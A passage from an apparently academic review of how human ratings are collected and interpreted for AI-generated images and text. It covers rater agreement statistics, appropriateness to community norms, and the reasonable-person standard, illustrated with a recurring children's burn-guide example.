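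The choice of raters mattered as much as the wording. With light screening, workers spent about 12 seconds on each image, alpha was about 0.1, and the generated images scored 3.81 out of 5 for realism. In the group with the highest agreement, workers spent about 25 seconds, alpha was 0.53 for realism and 0.44 for match with the prompt, and the generated images scored only 2.65 for realism. If the faster workers weren't paying attention, as Otani and colleagues suspect, their carelessness raised the generator's score as well as adding noise. *SCOOTER* (2025) later criticised the team's recommended procedure for lacking attention checks.

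Agreement also depends on the prompts. In the main study, alpha for ordinary captions was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for match to the prompt. It fell to 0.13 and 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

### What papers report now

Some recent papers on image generation report agreement between raters. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people labelled 600 images, with three people per image and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. *TerraVis* (2026) tested whether images were consistent with how the world works and reports an alpha of 0.69 on one set of prompts and 0.51 on another. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) also reports alpha for its three ratings per image. *UltraText Bench* (2026) used ten human raters but states that it does not report agreement between them.

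These examples show that practice has improved since Otani and colleagues found no paper that reported agreement, but not by how much. The best recent count comes from research on long-form text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers with human evaluations and found that 46% reported agreement. The share was 51% among papers that reported using more than one rater. These figures are approximate because the people who coded the papers matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

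Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on AI agents gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance, but he chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so they aren't a representative sample. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cites a survey of work on video generators in which many studies omitted even the number of raters. More than a few papers on image generators probably still don't report agreement.

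### Marking flaws instead of scoring pictures

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., 2026) argues that the way raters answer should fit the skill they are judging. Six raters with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judged visual flaws in images from 30 prompts and three generators. They first scored each image from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.39. On 62.2% of the images, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, which the team calls extreme disagreement.

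The same raters then used a digital brush to mark the regions that looked wrong, and the share of pixels they marked became the score. Alpha rose to 0.82, and extreme disagreement fell to zero.

The fall to zero is weak evidence of better agreement, because the team defined extreme disagreement as a gap of at least 40% of the scoring range. On the five-point scale, two raters only have to differ by two points. With the brush, the areas they mark have to differ by at least 40% of the whole image, and flaws are rarely that large. In the team's later test of four generators, raters marked less than 1% of the image on average, so such a gap would have been very rare.

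The rise in alpha is better evidence, because alpha measures disagreement relative to the spread of the scores raters gave. But the brush score measures only area, so two raters who mark equal areas in different places count as agreeing, and a small sixth finger counts for less than a large patch of mild blur.

The other experiments have fewer of these problems. For text inside images, alpha was 0.63 when raters gave a yes-or-no answer about the whole text and 0.89 when they checked it word by word. For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. That fell to 2.5% when they saw three reference pictures beside the image, and alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, then to 0.64 when they could also give a graded answer. For the burn guide, a page from a first-aid manual would serve the same purpose as the reference pictures.

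Smaller changes may also help. *TerraVis* asked raters whether an image had any visible inconsistency before they scored it. Corneanu (2025) reports in *Structured Human Assessment of Text-to-Image Generative Models* that raters agree more when a series of questions guides them.

### From 83.8% agreement to a kappa of 0.49

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, tuned an image generator on prompts about coloured shapes, using a program to check the results. Three people then compared the tuned versions with baselines on the same 400 pairs of images, with ties allowed. The paper reports 83.8% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, two figures that can give quite different impressions of how well the raters agreed.

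The first figure leaves out ties. Three raters form three pairs of people, so there are 1,200 cases in which we can compare two people's answers:

| | Cases | Same answer | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people chose an image | 1,057 | 886 | 83.8% |
| At least one person called a tie | 143 | 21 | 14.7% |
| All cases | 1,200 | 907 | 75.6% |

When one person called a tie, the other usually didn't, so including ties lowers raw agreement to 75.6%.

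The correction for chance accounts for the rest of the gap. A kappa of 0.49 implies that the raters would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, since (0.756 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.49. If the three answers had been equally common, chance agreement would have been only 33%. It was higher because the tuned versions won most comparisons, so two raters who each tended to choose the tuned version would often agree even without looking closely.

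Both figures are correct, and neither undermines the study's main result, because each rater favoured the version trained on shapes over its baseline for every group of prompts. People can disagree about many individual pairs and still agree about which generator is better on average. The modest kappa matters more if a developer uses each pair as a training example.

### Three sources of disagreement

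A kappa near zero, like an even split of votes, can mean either that people have no preference or that they have opposite ones. Two randomly chosen raters agree about half the time if everyone clicks at random, but also if half of the raters always choose burn guides with charming pictures and the other half always choose plain ones.

| Source | Burn guide example | If the same person judges again | What helps |
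|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks without reading the advice | The answer often changes | Screening, checks and more time |
| Unclear question | "Better" means prettier to one rater and medically sounder to another | The answer stays the same | Separate, specific questions |
| Real difference in taste or values | One parent likes jokes in a first-aid guide and another finds them offensive | The answer stays the same | Reporting the split |

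Carelessness lowers agreement and is common in paid online work. In *CROC* (2025), alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.66 across 26 batches of online ratings, despite attention checks. Three in-house raters reached 0.60 on a smaller set. Honest mistakes also lower agreement. The raters in *NegT2IBench* agreed less about what an image should leave out (a kappa of 0.60) than about what it should include (0.73), probably because absence is harder to check.

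Asking the same person again helps detect both problems. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored a set of images after six months. The two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54, which counts near misses as smaller disagreements. Most changes were by one level, and sometimes the rater lowered a score after noticing a mistake, such as a person using a cane in the wrong situation. If one person agrees only moderately with their own earlier scores, we can't expect two people to agree very closely.

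*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some inconsistent raters have no real opinion and answer only because someone asked. Removing the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful text changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistent answers evidently don't always cancel out. But some of those raters may have been weighing real considerations differently each time, so removing them can also remove information.

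Repeating a question to the same raters won't reveal that they understand it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may consistently take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In Zhu and colleagues' graphic design study, designers also marked each image as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning content that departed from the prompt. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Most disagreements were between "no" and "minor", and individual designers marked from 3% to 26% of images as having major hallucinations, so they were probably using different thresholds.

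Careful raters still differ in their preferences, even when the question is clear. In *GENFIG1* (2026), experts who ranked generated figures for research papers agreed only moderately, partly because some cared more about visual design and others about how much information a figure contained. In Zhu and colleagues' study, professional designers' overall rankings of designs had an alpha of about 0.19. These rankings were still more consistent than chance, and the shared signal was about twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony.

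It can be hard to tell from the answers alone why raters disagree. In *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026), four of five raters preferred the paper's method for cleaning up microscope images in 68% to 86% of comparisons, while the fifth showed no clear preference. The fifth rater may have been careless or seen no important difference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement about preferences often reflects differing values, but acknowledges that it is still hard to separate from error. It calls for developers to release every rater's answers, as the HelpSteer2 team eventually did after first publishing only averages.

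### What a majority vote hides

In Mei and colleagues' review, 38% of the text papers that explained how they resolved disagreements used majority vote, the most common method. Image researchers use it too, as in *Alchemist* (2025), where the majority of three professional raters decided each comparison.

Suppose burn guides A and B are identical except that A includes a cartoon that makes fun of a crying child. Of 100 parents, 70 prefer A because they find it slightly more entertaining, and 30 prefer B because they find A offensive. If three randomly chosen parents judge the pair, A wins a majority 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a training set that keeps only the winner then records only that A is better.

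If the cartoon is worth +1 to each parent who likes it and −10 to each parent it offends, the total is 70 − 300 = −230, so B is the better choice by this measure. These numbers are made up, and the sum assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's feelings, which is debatable. But a developer who rejects the sum may still want to know that 30% of parents found the guide offensive, particularly if most of them belong to one community.

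A developer could find the problem by asking each parent whether either guide is unacceptable, and by keeping the individual answers.

### What happens when researchers discard disputed pairs

Researchers often remove pairs on which raters disagree, since such pairs seem to have no clear answer. If two raters agree 95% of the time on 500 pairs and 55% of the time on another 500, their overall agreement is 75%. Discarding the second group raises agreement to 95% without any change in the raters' judgments.

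Agreement measured after filtering is weak evidence about the raters, and this includes the 95.6% that Hu and colleagues reported for Multimodal RewardBench 2. In an extreme case, three people could choose between images by flipping coins. They would all make the same choice for about a quarter of the pairs, and if researchers kept only those pairs, agreement would be 100%.

Filtering out pairs on which raters disagree also narrows what a dataset measures. If raters agree about missing fingers but disagree about humour, the remaining pairs will be mostly about fingers, and a reward model can do very well on the test without learning anything about humour. This is acceptable if the developer wants to test only clear mistakes and describes the test that way, but it's a problem if the result is presented as a measure of human preference in general.

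*EvalMuse-40K* (2024) used a less drastic method. When an image's scores differed by two points or more, it collected three more ratings, for a total of six. The extra ratings can show whether the first disagreement was a fluke or people really are divided.

### High agreement and wrong answers

We can learn less from individual ratings when raters disagree, but agreement doesn't make the ratings valid. Caban points out that raters can agree perfectly about something that misrepresents what the researchers wanted to measure. The easiest way to raise agreement is often to ask an easier question. For example, almost everyone would agree about which burn guide has more pictures, but that wouldn't help a parent choose between them.

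Raters who share a mistake can agree perfectly. If every parent on a panel accepts the guides that recommend ice and rejects those that recommend water, their kappa is 1. A panel of nurses would do the opposite, and their kappa would also be 1.

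## Appropriateness: whether an output fits its setting

Whether a picture suits a burn guide depends on who will read the guide and where, whereas advice to put ice on a burn is bad in any setting. A nursing textbook could include a generator's sharp, realistic close-up of a blistered hand. The picture would be wrong in a guide for a ten-year-old because it could frighten the child, and some parents would probably complain.

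Appropriateness is the fit of an output to the norms of its setting, role and audience. It can come apart from the other qualities that people look for in a picture:

| The close-up of a blistered hand | In a nursing textbook | In a guide for a ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: is it sharp and well lit? | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy: does it show a burn correctly? | Yes | Yes |
| Safety: does it avoid encouraging dangerous treatment? | Yes | Yes |
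| Popularity: do most readers like it? | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| Appropriateness: does it fit the setting? | Yes | No |

Whether a picture is appropriate is a separate question from whether its viewers like it. Nursing students may need a gruesome picture even if they find it unpleasant, while many ten-year-olds love gruesome pictures. Appropriateness overlaps with safety if we count a child's distress as harm, but many inappropriate pictures, such as a grinning cartoon mascot on a funeral notice, harm nobody.

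### Context, sanctions and change

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of appropriateness for AI. It describes appropriateness as guiding people by encouraging some kinds of conduct, dress and speech and discouraging others. What is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture. Talking loudly is fine in a park but not in a cinema during the film. Someone may joke about their own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped. An AI assistant for comedy writing can swear, but one for a kindergarten teacher can't, even if both run on the same language model.

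Sanctions hold these standards in place. Leibo and colleagues define sanctions as words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. They range from gossip and sharp remarks to expulsion from a group. A norm exists when strangers, not just members of one family, share a customary pattern of sanctions that encourages a behaviour or discourages its opposite. In the burn guide example, a parent's complaint to the school would be a sanction.

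Norms are also arbitrary, in that a community could have settled on different ones. Christians, for example, have fought over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. A violation is no less serious to the people involved because the norm is arbitrary, but a developer can't work out such norms by studying the picture, so someone has to find out what the community approves of.

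Human judgements are therefore more central to appropriateness than to first aid. Everyone at a school could believe that ice is good for burns and be mistaken, but if they all approve of a picture, it is hard to see what would make it inappropriate there. Individuals can still misjudge what their neighbours approve of, and outsiders' votes may be irrelevant. Liking a picture also differs from approving of it, since a parent may enjoy a rude cartoon and still object to it in a school handout.

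Standards change too, sometimes quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group. Other norms last for generations. Ratings of appropriateness therefore go out of date at a rate that is hard to predict.

What a community considers appropriate may be morally wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and norms today can support discrimination. A generator's pictures could therefore fit their setting and still demean people.

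### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers are wrong to treat human preferences as the basic thing an AI system should satisfy. It is a broad critical review that presents none of its arguments as decisive. Much of it concerns rational choice in general, but the part that bears on generators has three premises: preferences leave out the reasons behind people's values, raters often apply a standard instead of stating what they want, and systems should meet standards that fit their role.

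**Preferences leave out reasons.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as "kind", "respectful" or "frightening". The usual mathematical model of choice includes none of these. In it, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β × utility in place of each score. Training a reward model on votes therefore assumes that a rater maximises a single quantity and sometimes makes mistakes. A nurse may pick the close-up because it shows the blisters clearly, and a parent may reject it because it is frightening, but their votes only raise or lower its score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another,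 such as clarity against a child's peace of mind. They also cite a result that choices alone can't separate what people value from the mistakes they make, because the same choices could in principle come from someone who always picks what they like least.

The best argument against collecting written reasons is that a reward model doesn't need them if it predicts the judgements. Suppose parents keep rejecting graphic pictures in children's guides and nurses keep choosing them for textbooks. A model that receives the setting along with the picture can learn this pattern without anyone writing the word "frightening". This argument works for settings that the votes cover well but is weaker for new ones. If every graphic picture in the data were also dark and blurry, the votes wouldn't show which feature the parents objected to, whereas one written reason might.

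**Raters often apply standards.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that common training methods treat a judgement under a particular norm as an overall preference. Leibo and colleagues similarly compare raters to juries. A company can tell raters to apply its rubric and ignore their own tastes, so a rater who finds an image of a blistered hand fascinating may still mark it unsuitable for children.

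Defenders of preference data can welcome this, because judgements made under a standard are what a developer needs to measure appropriateness, and the same formulas can turn them into scores. That seems right as long as all the raters received the same standard and the record includes it. However, faults in the standard will carry over into the judgements. If the rubric bans all pictures of injuries, careful raters will reject even the close-up for the nursing textbook.

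**The standards for a system should fit its role.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general-purpose assistant against the ideal of a good assistant, and a narrower tool against criteria specific to its task. All the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards. For the burn guide, the standard might be what parents, teachers and nurses expect of a good illustrator of children's first-aid books.

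To elicit the agreed standard, somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, ask them, and combine conflicting answers, which brings back many of the problems of collecting votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not propose to do without human judgement, so this objection is not decisive against their plan. Asking people what a school's handouts should be like differs from asking which handout they like, and people can accept a standard that goes against their own taste.

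It is less clear what to do when stakeholders can't agree. Leibo and colleagues expect disagreements over values to persist, and favour compromise, toleration and many differently tuned systems over one shared standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour multiple systems with different norms. This helps a school that can choose its own generator, but a company with one default setting will still disappoint some stakeholders.

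### Three communities set their own standard

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes an attempt to get a standard of appropriateness from the people it concerns. The researchers worked with three organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each community first collected 400 real photographs, with descriptions, to show how it wanted to be depicted. For one Kenyan organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners, this involved a workshop with 16 people, school visits, and consultations with more than 50 members over three months.

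The resulting standard covers much more than accuracy. Pictures should show blind learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates and taking part in varied activities. The community's representative would rate such a picture highly even if the device looked slightly wrong.

One designated lead per community then rated generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images each. The team had first asked for comparisons between images, but the leads found many of them difficult. One image might portray a disabled adult as childlike while another left out the disability, and the leads couldn't consistently say which was worse.

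The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model on each lead's ratings to make a "community scorer". They tested it on 90 to 120 images per community, made from new prompts and rated by the same lead. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match and runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on the order of 75% of pairs.

| | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
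|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the leads' ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

HPSv2 poorly predicted what these communities wanted, which is some of the most direct evidence that a model of popular taste can miss a particular community's standard. The community scorers clearly outperformed the same model without the leads' ratings. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, was not statistically significant after correction for testing three communities.

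The scorers also worked reasonably well as filters. They let through 20–50% of the images that the leads had rated as bad, while the untuned model let through 95–100%. They kept 69–90% of the good ones. The researchers had removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them, so the scorers may not catch such images.

A more basic limit is that one person gave all the ratings for each community. The researchers chose this deliberately, because the leads had earned the authority to speak for their communities during months of consultation. But the figures measure how well a scorer predicts the lead's ratings, and the study didn't test whether other members would give the same ones. The leads are also not perfectly consistent. The rater mentioned earlier, whose two rounds of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54, was the Kenyan lead for vision impairment. The scorer reached only 0.24 with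 that lead's ratings, so inconsistency explains only part of its errors.

### What generators fill in by default

A prompt leaves many details open, and how a generator fills them in may suit some communities better than others. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six image-generation systems 960 prompts that described social situations without specifying any values. One prompt was for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture could show students raising their hands while the teacher leads, or the teacher leaning in to listen to a student.

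Three model judges looked for visible evidence of each side of six cultural contrasts, such as hierarchy against equality. An image counted as supporting a side if at least two judges found evidence for it. The score for a contrast is

(images supporting only side A − images supporting only side B) / images supporting A, B or both.

If 15 images support only hierarchy, 75 only equality and 10 both, the score is (15 − 75)/100 = −0.60.

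All six systems leaned strongly towards equality, with scores from −0.60 to −0.79. They also tended to favour enjoyment over restraint and long-term over short-term thinking. They leaned less strongly towards individualism, with scores from −0.02 to 0.34. Writing the prompts in Chinese instead of English barely changed the results. With English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 on average, but most systems still leaned the same way on every contrast.

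So the defaults are fairly uniform across these systems. This doesn't show whether they are inappropriate, because Lyu and colleagues measured which values the pictures show and didn't ask viewers whether the pictures fit their own classrooms or homes. A national average wouldn't answer that question either, since a school in Shanghai may well want its teachers to lean in and listen.

The study also gives reason for caution about model judges. In a separate test, three people and three model judges compared 60 pairs of images and chose the image in each pair that expressed a given value more strongly, or said that the two were about the same.

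| Who is compared | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| One model judge with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| Majority of judges with majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

The judges agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. Most of the gap came from pairs that people considered equal. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while the judges' majority did so for only five. When most people chose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges were therefore mostly finding differences that people thought too small to matter. A developer who checked only the judges' agreement with one another would have missed this problem.

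Agreement was higher on the simpler question of whether a value was present at all, which the main scores are based on. On 60 images, people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.62, and the judges agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.65. However, the people were reviewing evidence that the models had proposed, which may have made it easier to agree.

### DIVE: who finds an image harmful

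Communities can also disagree about a single image. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images generated from them. The images came from a public challenge to find prompts that produce unsafe pictures. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Roughly 20 to 30 people rated each image from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for themselves and once for how others would see it.

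Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. This figure isn't typical of generated images, because Rastogi and colleagues favored images for the study on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had split most evenly. The differences between groups are more informative. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores an image as more harmful than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

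| | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black compared with White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z compared with Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, and knowing one rater's background would barely help us predict their answer, but the differences can still change a panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and looked for images that one group would usually flag as unsafe and everyone else would usually pass. Among 450 images involving bias, they found 24 to 28 for each of the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups, or about 6%. Policy-trained raters and two automatic safety classifiers also passed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful.

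Balancing a panel of raters on one characteristic may not be enough. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with raters outside their group. For Generation Z as a whole, the ratio was 1.04, so a panel balanced only by age could easily miss the view shared by its Black members.

The question about others is closer to asking about norms, since it asks how other people would react. Groups differ less on that question, which suggests that people can partly set aside their own reactions, although they may just be guessing what an average person would say. But the question doesn't specify which others, or where they would see the image. For example, an image for the DIVE prompt "Police brutality" could be appropriate in a news report but not in a colouring book. DIVE is good evidence that perceived harm varies with the viewer, but it can't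 show which images are appropriate in a given setting.

### What raters need to know

Ordinary preference votes also don't record what the voter wanted the picture for. Leibo and colleagues list what an AI system would need to know to behave appropriately, including the type of app, the region, people's social roles, the day's news and any holidays. They also list more sensitive facts, such as users' ages and identities, which raise problems of privacy and discrimination. Raters need much of the same information, but a developer can give them a description of an imaginary reader instead of a real person's data.

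For the burn guide, the instructions could include:

| What to tell raters | Example |
|---|---|
| Who will see the guide | Ten-year-olds, some of whom may have had burns |
| Where it will appear | A handout that a primary school sends home |
| Whose norms apply | Families and staff at a school in Nairobi |
| What it is for | Teaching first aid before an accident happens |
| What surrounds the picture | The text beside it and the other pictures |

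The question should then be about the setting. "Would parents or staff at this school object to this picture in this handout?" is better than "Which picture do you prefer?" Raters also need a way to answer "I don't know", as they had in DIVE, and space to give a reason. Asking them separately whether they object themselves helps keep personal reactions apart from reports about the community. The developer should also record the date of each answer, since the norms may change.

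The raters should belong to the community or have learned its standard from people who do, because telling a stranger that the school is in Nairobi won't teach them what its parents think. Written rules will cover only part of that standard. Leibo and colleagues point out that people follow many norms they can't put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Examples can help raters learn these norms, which is a good argument for the disability communities' collections of photographs.

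A developer can check whether the instructions made a difference by showing raters the same picture in different settings. Half could see the blistered hand in a nursing textbook and half in the school handout. If both halves give the same answers, the raters are probably judging the picture by its quality or their own taste, so their answers are weak evidence of whether it is appropriate.

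## Reasonableness: whether a sensible person would accept an output

An output is reasonable if a sensible person in the situation would accept it. A picture of a blistered hand can suit a nursing textbook but not a school handout, whereas putting ice on a burn is not sensible in any setting. Researchers who evaluate images often use "reasonable" to mean instead that the thing pictured could exist.

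### Plausible pictures and acceptable advice

*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (2025) requires a model to list every "unreasonable, contradictory, or physically impossible" detail of an object. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) collects typical examples of implausible details, such as a watch that emerges from an arm and a broom with an unusable grip. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) sorts such faults into categories, including impossible anatomy, objects that couldn't work and violations of physics. It also has a sociocultural category, which covers fake pictures of public figures in unlikely settings. This category is more about likelihood than possibility, since most of those scenes could happen.

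An output can pass one test and fail the other:

| Picture in the burn guide | Could it exist as shown? | Would a sensible parent accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelike child holding ice on a burn | Yes | No |
| A hand under a running tap, with its shadow falling towards the only lamp | No | Perhaps, since the child would still do the right thing |
| A dragon cooling its claw under a tap, as the user requested | No | Yes |
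| Tap water that flows upwards and misses the burn | No | No |

If a user asks for a dragon, a dragon is correct and a plausible lizard would be a mistake. The questions in *TerraVis* exclude murals, screens and other pictures within the picture, and they allow odd surfaces, such as skin that looks like wood, if the scene justifies them. But they count a living dragon as a violation. That makes sense for prompts about the real world, but not when the user asked for a dragon, so a plausibility check has to consider the prompt as well as the picture.

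### Appropriate, rational and typical

Appropriateness depends on a community's norms, which can conflict with good reasons. If families at a school have always put butter on burns, a guide that recommends butter fits their customs, but a parent who has read a first-aid manual would be right to reject it.

Economists use "rationality" to mean pursuing one's own goals effectively. A company might rationally fill a burn guide with advertisements for its own ointment, but a parent could reasonably refuse to use the guide. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which laypeople saw rationality as maximising preferences but expected a reasonable person to also consider moral concerns and the particular case.

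Something typical can also be unreasonable. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat operator without reliable radios argued that it had followed common practice. The court held that this didn't prove the operator had acted reasonably, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a necessary precaution. Still, most people would find it odd to call something unreasonable if nearly every careful person does it, so common practice seems to be some evidence that something is reasonable.

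### Tobia's experiments

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested how ordinary people use the word.

In the first experiment, 48 online workers estimated the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with those from an earlier study, in which other people had estimated the average and ideal amounts. In the second experiment, 59 people made the same judgements while imagining that they were on a jury. The third used 13 questions closer to real legal disputes. It had 217 participants in four groups, who estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amounts. Here are some of the means:

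| | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.19 | 2.87 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 3.52 | 4.48 |
| Weeks to return an online purchase | 3.57 | 5.96 | 5.78 | 4.53 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.08 | 35.47 | 32.41 | 30.93 |
| Percentage of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.80 | 22.17 | 31.55 | 18.47 |

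Tobia counted 17 of 20 reasonable amounts between the average and the ideal in the first experiment, 18 of 20 in the second, and 11 of 13 in the third, both with and without the legal framing. Where the reasonable amount falls between the two varies a lot. For television it is about halfway, while the reasonable number of lies is close to the ideal. Spending on car safety is an exception, since people without the legal framing gave a reasonable amount well above the ideal.

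Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is usual and what is good. A rival explanation is that people have different ideals and "reasonable" means the middle of them. If so, reasonable amounts should fall above and below the mean ideal about equally often. In each of the first two experiments, 19 of 20 fell on the same side of the mean ideal as the average amount, which counts against this explanation.

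The evidence is weaker in the third experiment, without the legal framing, where the ideal alone predicted the reasonable amount almost as well as the ideal and the average together. Different people also gave each kind of estimate, so the results describe groups and don't show that any one person blends the average and the ideal.

If raters judge reasonableness partly by common practice, those in a town where most people put ice on burns may find a burn guide that recommends ice more reasonable than the medical evidence warrants.

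### The same test in ten countries

Tobia and colleagues later gave 33 of these questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. They randomly assigned each person to estimate average, ideal or legally reasonable amounts, and compared the medians. In every country except India, the reasonable amount was between the other two, or equal to one of them, for at least 85% of the questions.

The amounts themselves differed widely. Asked about the number of loud events per year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, Italians gave an average of 30, an ideal of 12 and a reasonable number of 20, while Americans gave 12, 6 and 10. So people in two countries may disagree about what is reasonable partly because they have different ideas of what is normal.

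Counting ties makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Without them, the share falls to 48.5% in Lithuania, though it stays above half in eight other countries. In India, it was 30% with ties and zero without. Some Indian participants may have misunderstood the task, since the "ideal" percentage of bullied pupils was higher than the average one. Recruitment also varied, from paid panels to word of mouth, and the Lithuanian participants were under 20 on average. Six of the ten countries are European, so the study can't show that the pattern is universal.

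The study's most important limit for judging outputs is that it didn't test how far something must be from the reasonable amount before people call it unreasonable.

### Holding AI to the reasonable-person standard

American courts often judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that researchers should make this standard an explicit goal for AI systems. These systems now work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm, so Rane thinks we should expect at least as much of them as of a reasonable person in the same position.

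Developers usually count a model's errors, but Rane thinks the kind of error matters too, including whether people could understand it, work around it and limit the damage. For example, a burn guide that misspells "blister" and one that recommends ice each contain one error, but only the advice to use ice could injure a child.

Rane also draws on legal cases, including one from 1837 in which a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. After it burned down his neighbour's property, he argued that he hadn't been intelligent enough to foresee the danger, and the court rejected the excuse. By analogy, developers can't excuse harm by saying that everyone knows AI models behave erratically. In contract cases, courts look at what a reasonable person would have taken the words to mean, whatever the speaker privately intended. This standard suits AI because it is hard to say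 what a model intends. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information that its chatbot had made up.

Rane would exempt from the reasonableness standard systems that are useful because they find solutions people wouldn't, such as programs that play Go or predict how proteins fold, as long as they stay within those tasks. For policing algorithms, Rane treats reasonable human conduct as only a minimum.

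To make the standard easier to apply, *Emergent Alignment* (2026) turns it into a prompt for a language model, which labels an answer reasonable, neutral or unreasonable. The prompt describes a reasonable person as someone prudent and law-abiding who isn't careless and thinks about other people's safety. The model receives only a question and an answer, so its label may depend on assumptions about who is asking and what they already know.

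*Acting with AI* (2026) argues against asking courts to judge outputs, because most judges and juries lack expertise in machine learning. It proposes checking instead whether an AI agent's developers built in specific safeguards. The objection is good when an agent has taken a long series of actions that only an engineer could follow, but it is weaker for a burn guide, because a nurse can recognise bad advice without knowing how the model produced it.

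### Can language models predict what people find reasonable?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether language models could estimate lay judgements. Arbel repeated three published experiments using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a session with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answer in one condition to fit its answer in another. In many sessions, the model played a person with a specified age, education, income and political outlook.

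The first experiment was about people who had skipped a safety precaution and caused an accident. On the economic view, skipping the precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss, which is the cost of the injury multiplied by its probability. A $10 precaution against a 1% chance of a $5,000 injury is worth taking, because the expected loss is $50. The experiment varied whether the precaution was worth its cost and how many other people took it.

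| Increase in the negligence score, on a 21-point scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| If 90% of others take the precaution instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| If the precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 |

Common practice had a larger effect than cost in all but one of the models, as it did in people. But on average, the effect of common practice was about twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. In people, the effect of cost was too small to distinguish from chance.

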